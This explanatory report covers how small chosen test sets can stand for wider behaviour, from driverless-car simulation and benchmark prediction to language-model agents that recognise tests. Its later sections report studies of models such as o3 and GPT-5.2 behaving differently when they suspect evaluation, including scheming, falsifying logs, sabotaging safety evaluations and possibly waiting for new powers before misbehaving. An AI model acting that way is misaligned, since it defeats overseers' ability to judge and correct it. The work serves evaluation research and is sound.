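Autoware passed 69% of the cases, but this doesn't estimate how often it would avoid a crash on the road, because the researchers deliberately included difficult cases more often than they occur in real driving. In this test, they did not weight the results to correct for that. The licensing test can show that a system lacks a basic skill, as it did here, but Liu and colleagues don't claim that 14 scenarios cover everything a city driver needs.

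The traffic test does use weights. Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a route with intersections and roundabouts, among simulated cars that behaved differently on each lap. At every moment, the simulator identified the nearby car most likely to cause a crash by multiplying the natural probability of each possible manoeuvre by the chance that it would lead to a collision. It then made that car's dangerous manoeuvres up to 3,000 times more likely, capping their probability at 10% at intersections and 1% elsewhere. All the other cars drove normally. The weight for a lap is the product over all its moments of P/q, the natural probability of what the cars did divided by its probability in the test, so a lap with several unlikely manoeuvres has a very small weight.

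The researchers estimated that Autoware would have 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles. Human drivers averaged 3.00 per million miles in five years of Michigan crash records, about a thousandth of that rate. The comparison may overstate the gap somewhat, because the simulator also recorded impacts below 5 miles an hour, many of which people probably don't report. Even so, such a large gap leaves little doubt that the software wasn't ready for public roads.

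At three crashes per 1,000 miles, ordinary simulated driving would have been enough, since 10,000 miles would produce about 30 crashes. Importance sampling matters most for a policy about as safe as a person, which would take 10 million miles to crash that many times. The Autoware result therefore doesn't show how well importance sampling works where evaluators most need it.

The realism of the traffic is also hard to judge. With simulated human drivers in every car, the simulator produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the real figure of 3.00, partly because the researchers had adjusted how often the simulated drivers made mistakes to match crash records. They also excluded laps on which Autoware got stuck, and they gave it the exact positions of other road users instead of making it detect them with its own sensors. The estimate for Autoware therefore leaves out crashes caused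 by failing to detect something, which could be a large share of a real car's crashes.

The simulator used a model of human driving, in place of Autoware, to estimate which manoeuvres were dangerous. If a policy crashes in a situation that people handle easily, the simulator does not stage that situation more often. The estimate is still right on average because the situation occurs at its natural rate, but the test saves no time in finding these crashes, which are the failures that make learned policies hardest to trust.

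Random traffic revealed faults that nobody was looking for. When another car edged into a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes planned a new path around that car and then stopped permanently. This happened only when the two cars were in particular relative positions, so a list of fixed scenarios would probably have missed it. The researchers reported the fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it.

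### Choosing cases that reproduce a larger test

A developer with hundreds of versions of a policy may only need to know which is best. Sony AI faced this choice in early 2023, before it released Gran Turismo Sophy, a learned policy that races against players of the video game Gran Turismo 7. Testing every version against every kind of opponent would have taken too long. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (Morrill, Walsh and colleagues, 2023) introduced an algorithm called RPOSST that picks a few test cases to stand in for a large pool.

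RPOSST starts from a table of scores for a small group of existing policies, called tuning policies, on every case in the pool. It searches for a few cases, and a weight for each, whose weighted average score comes close to each tuning policy's score on the full test. It models this choice as a game in which a test designer picks the cases and weights, and an adversary then picks the policy for which the short test is least accurate.

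Sony AI's *RPOSST* (2023) gives an example with five policies and five opponents, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. The designer keeps one opponent as the test, and an adversary chooses the policy whose test score is furthest from its average over all five opponents. Only the best policy beats the toughest opponent, so a race against that opponent can't separate decent policies from hopeless ones. The adversary can choose a policy that scores −1 in that race but averages 0.4 over all five, an error of 1.4. If the designer keeps a middling opponent instead, the error can't exceed 0.6.

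The adversary can also choose how much each case matters in the full test, because the game's designers may later change their priorities, for example by caring more about cars leaving the track. To stop the adversary from being too pessimistic, the algorithm draws N combinations of policy and priorities at random and lets the adversary keep only the worst k. With k = 1 and N = 100, the designer prepares for roughly the worst 1% of outcomes. If k = N, the adversary keeps every combination, so the designer minimises the average error.

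The designer improves the weights over many rounds of this game. In the version that Morrill and colleagues used in their experiments, after T rounds the resulting test satisfies

loss of the chosen test ≤ loss of the best possible test with m cases + C√(m/T),

where the loss is the average error over the worst outcomes and C is a constant. Four times as many rounds halve the last term. The bound guarantees that the algorithm comes close to the best test of that size, but the best test may itself be poor. If no pair of opponents can represent the whole pool to within 0.3, more rounds of the game won't help.

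The short test is also meant for new policies, but the bound covers a new policy only if its results are a weighted average of the tuning policies' results, with the same weights in every case. Let eⱼ be the short test's error for tuning policy j, and let wⱼ be that policy's weight, where the weights add up to 1. The new policy's error is then the sum of wⱼeⱼ, which can't be larger than the largest eⱼ. A policy that loses to an opponent whom every tuning policy beats isn't such an average, and if the short test leaves that opponent out, the bound doesn't limit the policy's error.

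Morrill and colleagues raced 46 Gran Turismo policies against one another and used a selection algorithm, RPOSST, to reduce the 46 opponents to two. One won about half its races, so results against it give a good overall measure of strength. The other was weaker and helped separate the worst policies from the rest. The top three policies were the same against these two opponents as against all 46, with one twenty-third of the testing. When the researchers repeated the selection 100 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the policies, RPOSST chose the same pair 90% of the time.

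When a collision scored −1, the short tests had larger errors, and RPOSST did no better than simpler ways of choosing cases. This matters for driving because a safety test has to predict collisions. The hidden policies also came from the same collection as the tuning policies, so the experiment doesn't show how well a test against two opponents would assess a policy trained by a new method.

The short test RPOSST selects can only reproduce results on the pool it was drawn from. If none of the 46 opponents in that pool drives like an angry beginner, neither the full test nor the short one shows how a policy performs against such a driver.

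### Choosing questions from earlier answers

Educational testers have long used the answers of earlier students to build shorter exams. Their main tool is item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. A common version uses the formula

probability of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^(β − αθ)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, β is related to the question's difficulty and α is how strongly the answer depends on ability. With α = 1, the formula gives these probabilities.

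| | Easy question (β = 0) | Hard question (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker test-taker (θ = 1) | 73% | 27% |
| Stronger test-taker (θ = 3) | 95% | 73% |

Once testers have estimated α and β for every question, they can estimate a new student's ability from a few answers and predict the rest. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) applied this method to language models, using tests such as MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They collected the answers of 395 models and used three-quarters of the models to fit the formula. They estimated several abilities for each model instead of one, so that a model could be good at law and poor at physics.

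They then sorted the questions into 100 groups with similar values of α and β, and took one representative question from each. A new model answers only these 100. The method finds the abilities that make those answers most likely and uses them to predict the answers to the other 13,900 questions.

If the formula describes the new model badly, these predictions will be biased however many questions it answers. The method therefore combines the predicted score with the score on the chosen questions alone. For randomly chosen questions, the weight on the latter is

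λ = b²/(b² + v/n),

where b is the usual bias of the predictions, v is the variance of individual answers and n is the number of questions. With a bias of 3 percentage points and a variance of 0.2, λ is 31% for 100 questions and 82% for 1,000. The more questions the model has answered, the less the estimate depends on the formula.

On MMLU, the estimates from 100 chosen questions were within about 2 percentage points of the full score on average, and within 4 points for all but one of 99 models. 100 random questions would give an average error of about 3.7 points for a model that scores 70%. The method also worked for models newer than those used to fit it, and for 40 models specialised in fields such as biology or finance.

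Maia Polo and colleagues expected larger errors for a model that fails simple questions while answering complicated ones, or one much more capable than its predecessors. Adding questions can also improve precision less than expected. *Enough is enough*, a post on LessWrong, explains that precision grows in proportion to the number of questions only if the answers are related through ability alone. If two questions also test the same obscure fact, the second adds little. Under the formula given earlier for correlated networks, 100 questions whose answers still had a correlation of 0.05 after accounting for ability would be worth about 17 independent ones.

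### Models better than their predecessors

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025, *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*) compared 11 methods of predicting a model's full benchmark score from its answers to a few questions. They used 19 benchmarks, each with complete answers from at least 84 models. In one experiment, they fitted each method to a random three-quarters of the models and tested it on the rest. In another, they fitted it to the weaker half and tested it on the strongest 30%, which is closer to a developer's task of assessing a new, better model. The table shows the average error in percentage points when each test model answered 50 questions.

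| Method | New models similar to old ones | New models stronger than old ones |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Item response method from *tinyBenchmarks* | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Regression on random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random sets | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Predicted answers, corrected with real ones | 3.3 | 4.0 |

When the new models resembled the old ones, simple regression on random questions did better than most of the elaborate methods. Selecting questions carefully mattered much less than learning how answers to a few questions relate to the full score. But that learned relationship made predictions worse when the new models were stronger, probably because regression fitted to weak models keeps its predictions close to those models' scores. More questions barely helped. With 200 random questions, the regression was still wrong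 by 11.1 points, while the plain average was wrong by 2.0.

The item response method held up much better than regression, but it no longer had any advantage over a plain random sample. This is consistent with the good results Maia Polo and colleagues got with newer models. They tested the most recent quarter of their models, many of which may have been no better than older ones, while Zhang and colleagues deliberately left a gap in ability between the two groups.

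Only one method beat the plain average for stronger models, and its advantage was modest, with an error about 13% smaller. It predicts the new model's answer to every question from the old models' answers, then corrects the total using the new model's real answers. A few matched trials can correct a simulator in much the same way.

The methods depended on similarity as well as strength. Zhang and colleagues measured how often two models get the same questions right or wrong, compared with chance:

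similarity = (observed agreement − agreement by chance)/(1 − agreement by chance).

Two models that each answer 80% of questions correctly would, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 68% of them. If they match on 84%, their similarity is 0.5. For nearly every method, errors tended to be larger for models less similar to the old ones. The plain average showed no such tendency because it doesn't use the old models.

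Zhang and colleagues also conclude that a random sample twice as large beats every other method. Their averages support this for stronger models, where the error was 3.1 points with 100 random questions and 4.0 points with the best other method using 50. For similar models, however, three methods using 50 questions had a smaller error on average than the 3.3 points from 100 random questions.

*Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) also finds that random subsets often work well, but that results are unstable from one subset to another. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) makes predictions using responses from old models that didn't all answer the same questions, which makes the data easier to collect. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts scores on 133 benchmarks and estimates how reliable each prediction is, partly from the disagreement between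 predictors. These estimates could be valuable, but predictors fitted to the same old models may agree and all be wrong about a new model.

### Why hard cases may not vouch for easy ones

A learner driver who copes with a busy roundabout can almost certainly cope with a quiet one, so an examiner saves time by choosing the busy one. Item response theory formalises this reasoning: if all questions depend equally on a single ability, anyone has a better chance on an easier question than on a harder one. But the difficulty of each question is estimated from earlier test-takers' results, so the reasoning holds for a new test-taker, such as a learned policy, only if the same questions are easy and hard for it.

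Testing a policy only on hard cases guarantees very little about its wider performance unless we assume it does at least as well on easy ones. Suppose 95% of a taxi's drives are easy for people and 5% are hard, and a policy completes 90% of the hard ones in a test. If it does at least as well on the easy drives, it will complete at least 90% of all its drives. Without that assumption, it could fail every easy drive, so the test guarantees only 0.05 × 90%, or 4.5%.

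Autoware's results at Mcity don't closely match what human drivers find difficult. Learner drivers tend to struggle with turning across oncoming traffic, but Autoware turned left without a crash in all 53 cases. It crashed in 21 of the 57 cases where it was going straight and another car turned across its path. The researchers didn't match the two sets of cases for difficulty, and responding to a car that turns across your path can require a faster reaction, so the comparison is only suggestive.

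When pedestrians were crossing the road, Autoware passed every case at a crosswalk but failed 26 of the 33 cases away from one. In one failure, the pedestrian was 14.7 metres away at the start, which the researchers classed as low risk, and Autoware braked late and weakly. An examiner who had watched a human driver stop at 50 crosswalks wouldn't think to check whether the driver would also stop for someone crossing a little further down the road.

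Choosing cases by algorithm can make this problem worse. If every earlier test-taker stopped for people away from crosswalks, that case would not distinguish them, so an algorithm that selects informative cases would leave it out. A test built from human drivers' results would therefore tend to omit basic skills that nearly all drivers have but a network may lack. A test built from other networks' results should do better if some of those networks lacked the same skills.

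In games, too, results against a few opponents may not predict results against others. Morrill and colleagues note that a policy that beats a skilled opponent can usually beat an unskilled one, but that in complicated games one policy can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. KataGo's losses to an otherwise weak adversary fit this pattern.

Some testers of driverless cars concentrate on rare and extreme situations. Liu and colleagues argue against testing only these, citing research in which over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles occurred without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A test made up only of extreme cases would therefore leave out the circumstances of most crashes. The figure doesn't show that ordinary conditions are riskier per mile, because most driving takes place in them.

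### Fixed questions and the wider range of tasks

A short test that perfectly reproduces the results of a long one still has all the long one's limitations. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. The 2-point error in *tinyBenchmarks* is an error in estimating benchmark accuracy, the score on MMLU's fixed set of questions. Someone who wants to use the model cares about generalised accuracy, which covers similar questions that aren't in MMLU.

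Suppose a model answers 80% of all MMLU questions correctly and always gives the same answers. Its benchmark accuracy is then exactly 80%, with no margin of error. Suppose also that its accuracy varies between the 57 subjects with a standard deviation of 12 points. If we treat those subjects as a random sample of everything users might ask about, the margin of error for its average accuracy over all subjects is

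1.96 × 12/√57 = 3.1 points.

A 100-question version of MMLU can't reduce this margin, however well its questions are chosen, because it contains no information about subjects outside MMLU. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since MMLU's subjects aren't a random sample of the subjects users ask about.

The NIST publication that draws this distinction, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), recommends statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question and separate the sources of variation in scores. Evaluators can use these models to decide whether to add more questions of the same kind or more kinds of question. IET EngX's *Why AI benchmarks don't prove real world reliability* compares a benchmark score to the laboratory results of a hardware component that meets its specification and then fails in service.

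### Tuning against a known test

When a test is small and fixed, developers can also raise a policy's score while making the policy worse overall. Suppose a Gran Turismo team knows that the test will use only the two opponents that RPOSST chose. A change raises a policy's win rate against those two by 10 points and lowers it against the other 44 by 10. The policy's test score improves, but its average win rate over all 46 opponents falls by about 9 points. This can happen if the team simply keeps every change that improves the test score.

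shash42, in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, argues that a benchmark measures the simplest way to raise its score, which often turns out not to be the skill in its name. That is too pessimistic as a general rule, since the image classifiers that Recht and colleagues retested kept nearly the same ranking on new photographs. But a change that improves a score on thousands of varied photographs is likely to be a real improvement, which is much less certain for a change that improves results against two opponents.

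Evaluators can keep the test secret. In July 2026, NIST launched an evaluation programme that uses datasets hidden from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Hiding the datasets keeps the questions out of training data, though developers who repeatedly submit models could still learn something from the scores. Evaluators can also generate new cases each time, as happens on every lap of the Mcity traffic test.

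When a test has only a few cases, changing them makes results harder to compare over time. Morrill and colleagues describe a version of RPOSST that draws a different small set for every test, but they prefer the fixed version because its scores are comparable. A team could use a short, fixed test during development and keep a larger, secret one for the final decision.

### Conditions for relying on a chosen set of tests

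A small, chosen set of tests can support a claim about wider behaviour under these conditions. Which conditions apply depends on how the evaluators chose the cases.

- Evaluators know how often each staged hazard occurs in deployment. In the example of the child and the van, a hazard five times as common as they assumed makes the true crash rate five times the estimate.
- Every kind of situation in which the policy might fail has some chance of appearing. Mcity's 14 licensing scenarios leave out 28.5% of urban crash types, and only random traffic revealed the fault in the roundabout.
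- The test uses the whole system that will be deployed, in conditions close enough to real ones. The crash rate for Autoware leaves out errors by its sensors because the researchers bypassed them.
- The larger test that the chosen cases reproduce is itself a good guide to deployment. RPOSST's bound applies to the pool of opponents, and the 2-point error in *tinyBenchmarks* applies to MMLU's own questions.
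- The new policy resembles those that evaluators used to choose the cases. When Zhang and colleagues predicted the scores of stronger models, the average error of the best regression method rose from 2.7 to 12.8 points.
- Evaluators have checked some cases that people find easy. Autoware stopped for everyone at crosswalks and then hit people elsewhere in most cases.
- The chosen cases measure the outcome that matters. Two opponents were enough to pick out the fastest Gran Turismo policies, but the short tests were less accurate when collisions counted.
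- Developers have not tuned the policy against the chosen cases. In the racing example, tuning raised the score on the short test by 10 points while average performance fell by about 9.

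## What changes when the policy is a language-model agent that may recognise a test?

A driver who usually speeds will probably keep to the limit during a driving test, so the test shows how they drive when observed. Driving networks raise this problem much less, because their training is unlikely to have taught them about tests. A language-model agent is a language model that can also run commands, search the web or edit files to complete a task. Such models have trained on a great deal of text, including descriptions of how people test AI systems. Many of them can recognise that a situation is probably a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

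### Why more tests of the same kind don't help

If an agent's behaviour depends on whether a situation looks like a test, the evaluators measure one quantity and need another:

test result = P(misbehaviour | looks like a test)

needed for deployment = P(misbehaviour | looks like use)

The bar means "given that". Suppose an agent deletes a user's files without permission in 1 in 1,000 tasks that look like tests and 1 in 50 that look like use. After 10,000 recognisable test tasks, evaluators will estimate a rate of about 0.1%, with a margin of error of 0.06 percentage points. After a million, the margin falls to 0.006 percentage points, but the estimate is still about 0.1% and the rate in use is still 2%.

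When an agent can tell a test from deployment, the difference between them is a kind of distribution shift, but the usual remedy of adding the missing conditions to the test doesn't work. Engineers who worry about snow can add it to the test, but adding more cases that look like tests can't supply situations that don't. Importance sampling can't either, because it can only reweight situations that have some chance of appearing in the test.

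A system can detect a test and behave differently during it without understanding anything. *The Human Substitution Test as a Terminal Diagnosis for AI Evaluations* gives the example of Volkswagen, which programmed its cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Repeating the same test would only have produced the same low figure.

In practice, some real use looks like a test and some tests look like use. Let r be the share of test cases that look like tests, and s the share of real use that does. Let p₁ be the misbehaviour rate when a situation looks like a test, and p₂ the rate when it looks like use. The test then measures rp₁ + (1 − r)p₂, while the true rate in deployment is sp₁ + (1 − s)p₂. Subtracting the first from the second gives

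error = (r − s)(p₂ − p₁).

The error is zero if the agent behaves the same way in both situations (p₁ = p₂), or if tests and real use look like tests equally often (r = s). So the agent can often suspect a test without causing an error, as long as it does so equally often in real use. Ivanov, who designs tests of this kind, likewise argues in a forum comment that what matters is that models can't distinguish tests from use.

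### How well models recognise tests

Researchers usually measure recognition by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it came from a test. They report AUROC, which is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen one from deployment. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well language models recognise tests, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best of the nine models they tested scored 0.83 overall, and scores reached 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). Li and colleagues then tested 12 newer models on 746 transcripts, choosing for each model the questions that best brought out its ability. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each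 of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's earlier ones.

A model's score for recognising tests depends on which transcripts researchers compare. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-5.2 about its own transcripts, it labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of those from various standard tests but only 5.4% of those from real ChatGPT conversations, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.97. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions.

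A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper limit on what models recognise unprompted, provided that models answer honestly. Another approach is to read what models write while they work. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six openly available models wrote with their internal activity. They could distinguish test prompts from real ones using each model's internal activity, with an AUROC above 0.7. But when the models answered questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness. The internal signal also barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention testing.

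What a model writes is therefore a poor guide to what it has recognised, and changes in how often it mentions being tested are hard to interpret. The best-known change involved alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by not falsifying records. While OpenAI was training its model o3, the share of alignment-test samples in which o3 wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The rate on tests of ability stayed at zero. The rise occurred during a stretch of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve o3's abilities, included no alignment tests and came before any safety training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) discusses the figures, which come from a 2025 paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception.

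Evaluators of newer models have had the same difficulty. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Apollo, which had early access to the model, gave its strong evaluation awareness as one reason they couldn't properly assess its alignment. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo found statements about being tested in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may only mention them less often.

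### Acting differently because of a test

Recognition distorts a test only if it changes what the model does. The best evidence that it can comes from experiments that alter recognition while keeping the task the same. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that o3's statements about being in a test causally influenced how often it misbehaved. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers strengthened or weakened a model's internal signal that it is being tested and found that safety-related behaviour changed. These experiments show that the effect exists, but not how large it is in an ordinary test.

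To look for the effect in GPT-5.2, OpenAI researchers had another model read its reasoning and actions and rate, from 0 to 100, how much thoughts about scoring or oversight had influenced each decision. The average rating was 50.5 on tests for scheming (pursuing hidden aims), 72.7 on tests that tempt a model to cheat, 0.25 on a mathematics competition and 0.08 in real conversations. These ratings are weaker evidence than an experiment, because nobody ran the same tasks with the recognition removed.

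A model that reasons more about oversight doesn't always behave better. In one test of o3, the model completes a survey about its desire for power and then must give a safety board a copy of its answers. During capabilities training, it reasoned increasingly about who might be checking, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. In another test, where high scores would block the model's release, reasoning about oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples between that training and the released model, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

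In a test that pressed o3 to falsify a log, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7% over the same period, while reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

Recognising a test can also make a model look less safe than it is in deployment. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it detects that its actions there have no consequences. In the formula, p₂ is then smaller than p₁.

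### The case for trusting the tests anyway

One can reasonably argue that current models seldom act on this recognition, and that most tests are therefore still informative. GPT-5.2 labelled 99.9% of its transcripts from the mathematics competition as tests, yet thoughts about scoring had almost no apparent influence on its answers, and recognising a test doesn't help a model solve the problems in it.

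Even among the tests for scheming, explicit recognition was concentrated in a few. GPT-5.2 wrote that it was in an alignment test in 26.8% of the scheming samples, but nearly all of these cases came from one large test about sabotaging a safety evaluation. In eight of the 15 scheming tests, it never wrote this.

The argument is weaker for tests of what a model would do unobserved. *The Human Substitution Test* proposes imagining a competent person with their own agenda in the model's place and asking whether the test would still work. A translator who takes a French exam has no reason to hide their French, so the exam works. An employee who knows when managers review their work will be on their best behaviour then. Job interviews predict performance poorly for the same reason. The essay argues that if a test wouldn't work on the imagined person, it works on an AI system only until the system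 becomes capable enough to defeat it.

This comparison shows which tests depend on the assumption that a model has no agenda, but it doesn't show that any current model has one. A licensing authority makes a similar assumption about drivers, but police and speed cameras continue to check them after they pass the test. The essay recommends that AI also be checked after deployment, through continued monitoring, independent audits and incident reports.

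### Tests built from real conversations

To make a test harder to recognise, evaluators can try to make it look like real use. The easiest way is to build it from records of real use. OpenAI introduced this approach as "production evaluations" in December 2025 and extended it in June 2026 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues).

The researchers draw messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and remove identifying details. They delete everything that came after each message in its conversation and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies showing each kind is the forecast of how often it will occur in real use. After release, the researchers run the same checks on the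 new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

They tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. They finalised the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, although they had improved the method after the model's release. The table shows the rates per 100,000 replies for six of the 20 kinds.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
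|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning treated as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

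OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. In the first row, the rate more than tripled, and the method predicted this almost exactly. The worst forecast was in the last row, where the method predicted a large fall but the rate rose to 21 times the forecast.

Across three releases, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the observed rates on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for the assumption that nothing would change from the previous model. By the researchers' main measure of accuracy, the forecasts were no better on average than that assumption. They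 were closer in eight of the 11 cases where the rate changed by at least half, but a developer can't know before release which cases those will be.

The method's clearest advantage is in predicting whether a problem will get better or worse. Where the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that caused trouble before, got it right in 7 of 13. Three of their six misses concerned extremist content, where neither model failed on any test prompt, so the predicted change was zero. The existing tests probably did worse because their prompts were chosen for being difficult, which makes them a poor sample of ordinary use. Test recognition probably doesn't explain the result, because these prompts also come from real conversations.

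The simulated conversations also look much less like tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations, so r − s in the formula is about −0.003, compared with about 0.95 for standard tests. If these labels capture the recognition that affects behaviour, the error shrinks by a factor of more than 300.

However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations in that comparison, whereas in a real forecast a new model continues conversations that an older model began. Li and colleagues found that models rated conversations with Claude as more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini models, even after the researchers had regenerated the last nine messages. The original model may matter less when both models are versions of GPT, but the comparison with GPT-5.2 didn't test this.

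Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service. They estimate that without those differences, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Such differences are hard to avoid when testing agents, because an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another model imitate the tools, with access to the original results and a copy of the code from that time. When a model tried to pick the real transcript from pairs of real and simulated ones, it chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With a basic imitation of the tools, it chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time.

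OpenAI also doesn't expect its experiments to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages. Old conversations can't show what a model would do with powers that no earlier model had, so a model that strategically waits for such powers before misbehaving would pass any test built from those conversations.

Outside researchers face a further obstacle, because they don't have the company's records. In their place, Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still small enough for a rough independent check.

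### Simulated users and real ones

Williams and colleagues simulated only one reply per conversation, because simulating several didn't meaningfully improve their estimates in early experiments. But many agent tests need a whole conversation and use a second language model to play the user. The results of these tests can be wrong even if the agent doesn't recognise that it is being tested, because the simulated user doesn't behave like a person.

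*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's success with real and simulated users on τ-bench, a test in which the agent handles customer-service requests for an airline and a shop. In the study, 451 people played the customer across the test's 165 tasks, and 31 simulated users then did the same tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2 throughout, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the simulated users, reaching as much as 77.8%.

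The simulated customers were too easy to help. Real people tend to begin with something like "I need help with a return", and the agent has to ask for the rest. Simulated customers often gave their name, email address and order number at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. Such polite, complete messages might also help an agent recognise the test.

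Making the simulation more lifelike is difficult. Zhou and colleagues gave one simulated user a description of how people had behaved and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its behaviour became more human, but the average gap between the agent's success rates with the simulated user and with people grew from 18 to 29 percentage points.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with simulated users can either underestimate or overestimate an agent's success with people. The study used 18 of the shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent, and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five attempts with a simulated user, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five. Chance explains some of this, because five attempts give only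 a rough estimate of a task's difficulty. An agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row.

The agent's success also depended on the customer. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 or over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the 33.4% comes from only 22 people. The simulated user matched speakers of Standard American English best, so a developer who relied on it would misjudge the agent's performance most for customers whom the agent served worse.

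Later research is developing better ways to check simulated users. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes CUE, a method for assessing whether simulated users reproduce the successes and failures of real conversations. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) cites two studies in which the simulator's design substantially affected how closely its results matched people's judgements.

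Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons between agents, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Evaluators could also use the tasks run with both kinds of user to correct the simulated success rate, as roboticists do with a few real trials. But the people in both studies were role-playing from written instructions, and a customer who has actually lost a booking may be less patient with the agent.

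## What have driverless cars shown after deployment, and how are they approved?

Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several US cities, so researchers can compare their behavior with what was expected. No company could have known before deployment how often its cars would kill someone, because fatal crashes are too rare to measure through test driving.

### The miles needed to measure a death rate

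*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

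A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Other claims need even more driving, as the report's main results show.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than people's (if the test has no failures) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
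| The rate is lower than people's (if it is truly 20% lower) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row gives the distance the cars would have to drive for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the cars' death rate were only 5% lower than human drivers', that distance would be 215 billion miles.

Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so evaluators can measure the injury rate with about a seventieth of the driving. A system that causes fewer injuries will probably cause fewer deaths too, but the two rates may not fall by the same proportion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving alone, and that some uncertainty would remain when the cars went on sale.

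### Waymo's crash record

When that report appeared, Google's self-driving cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

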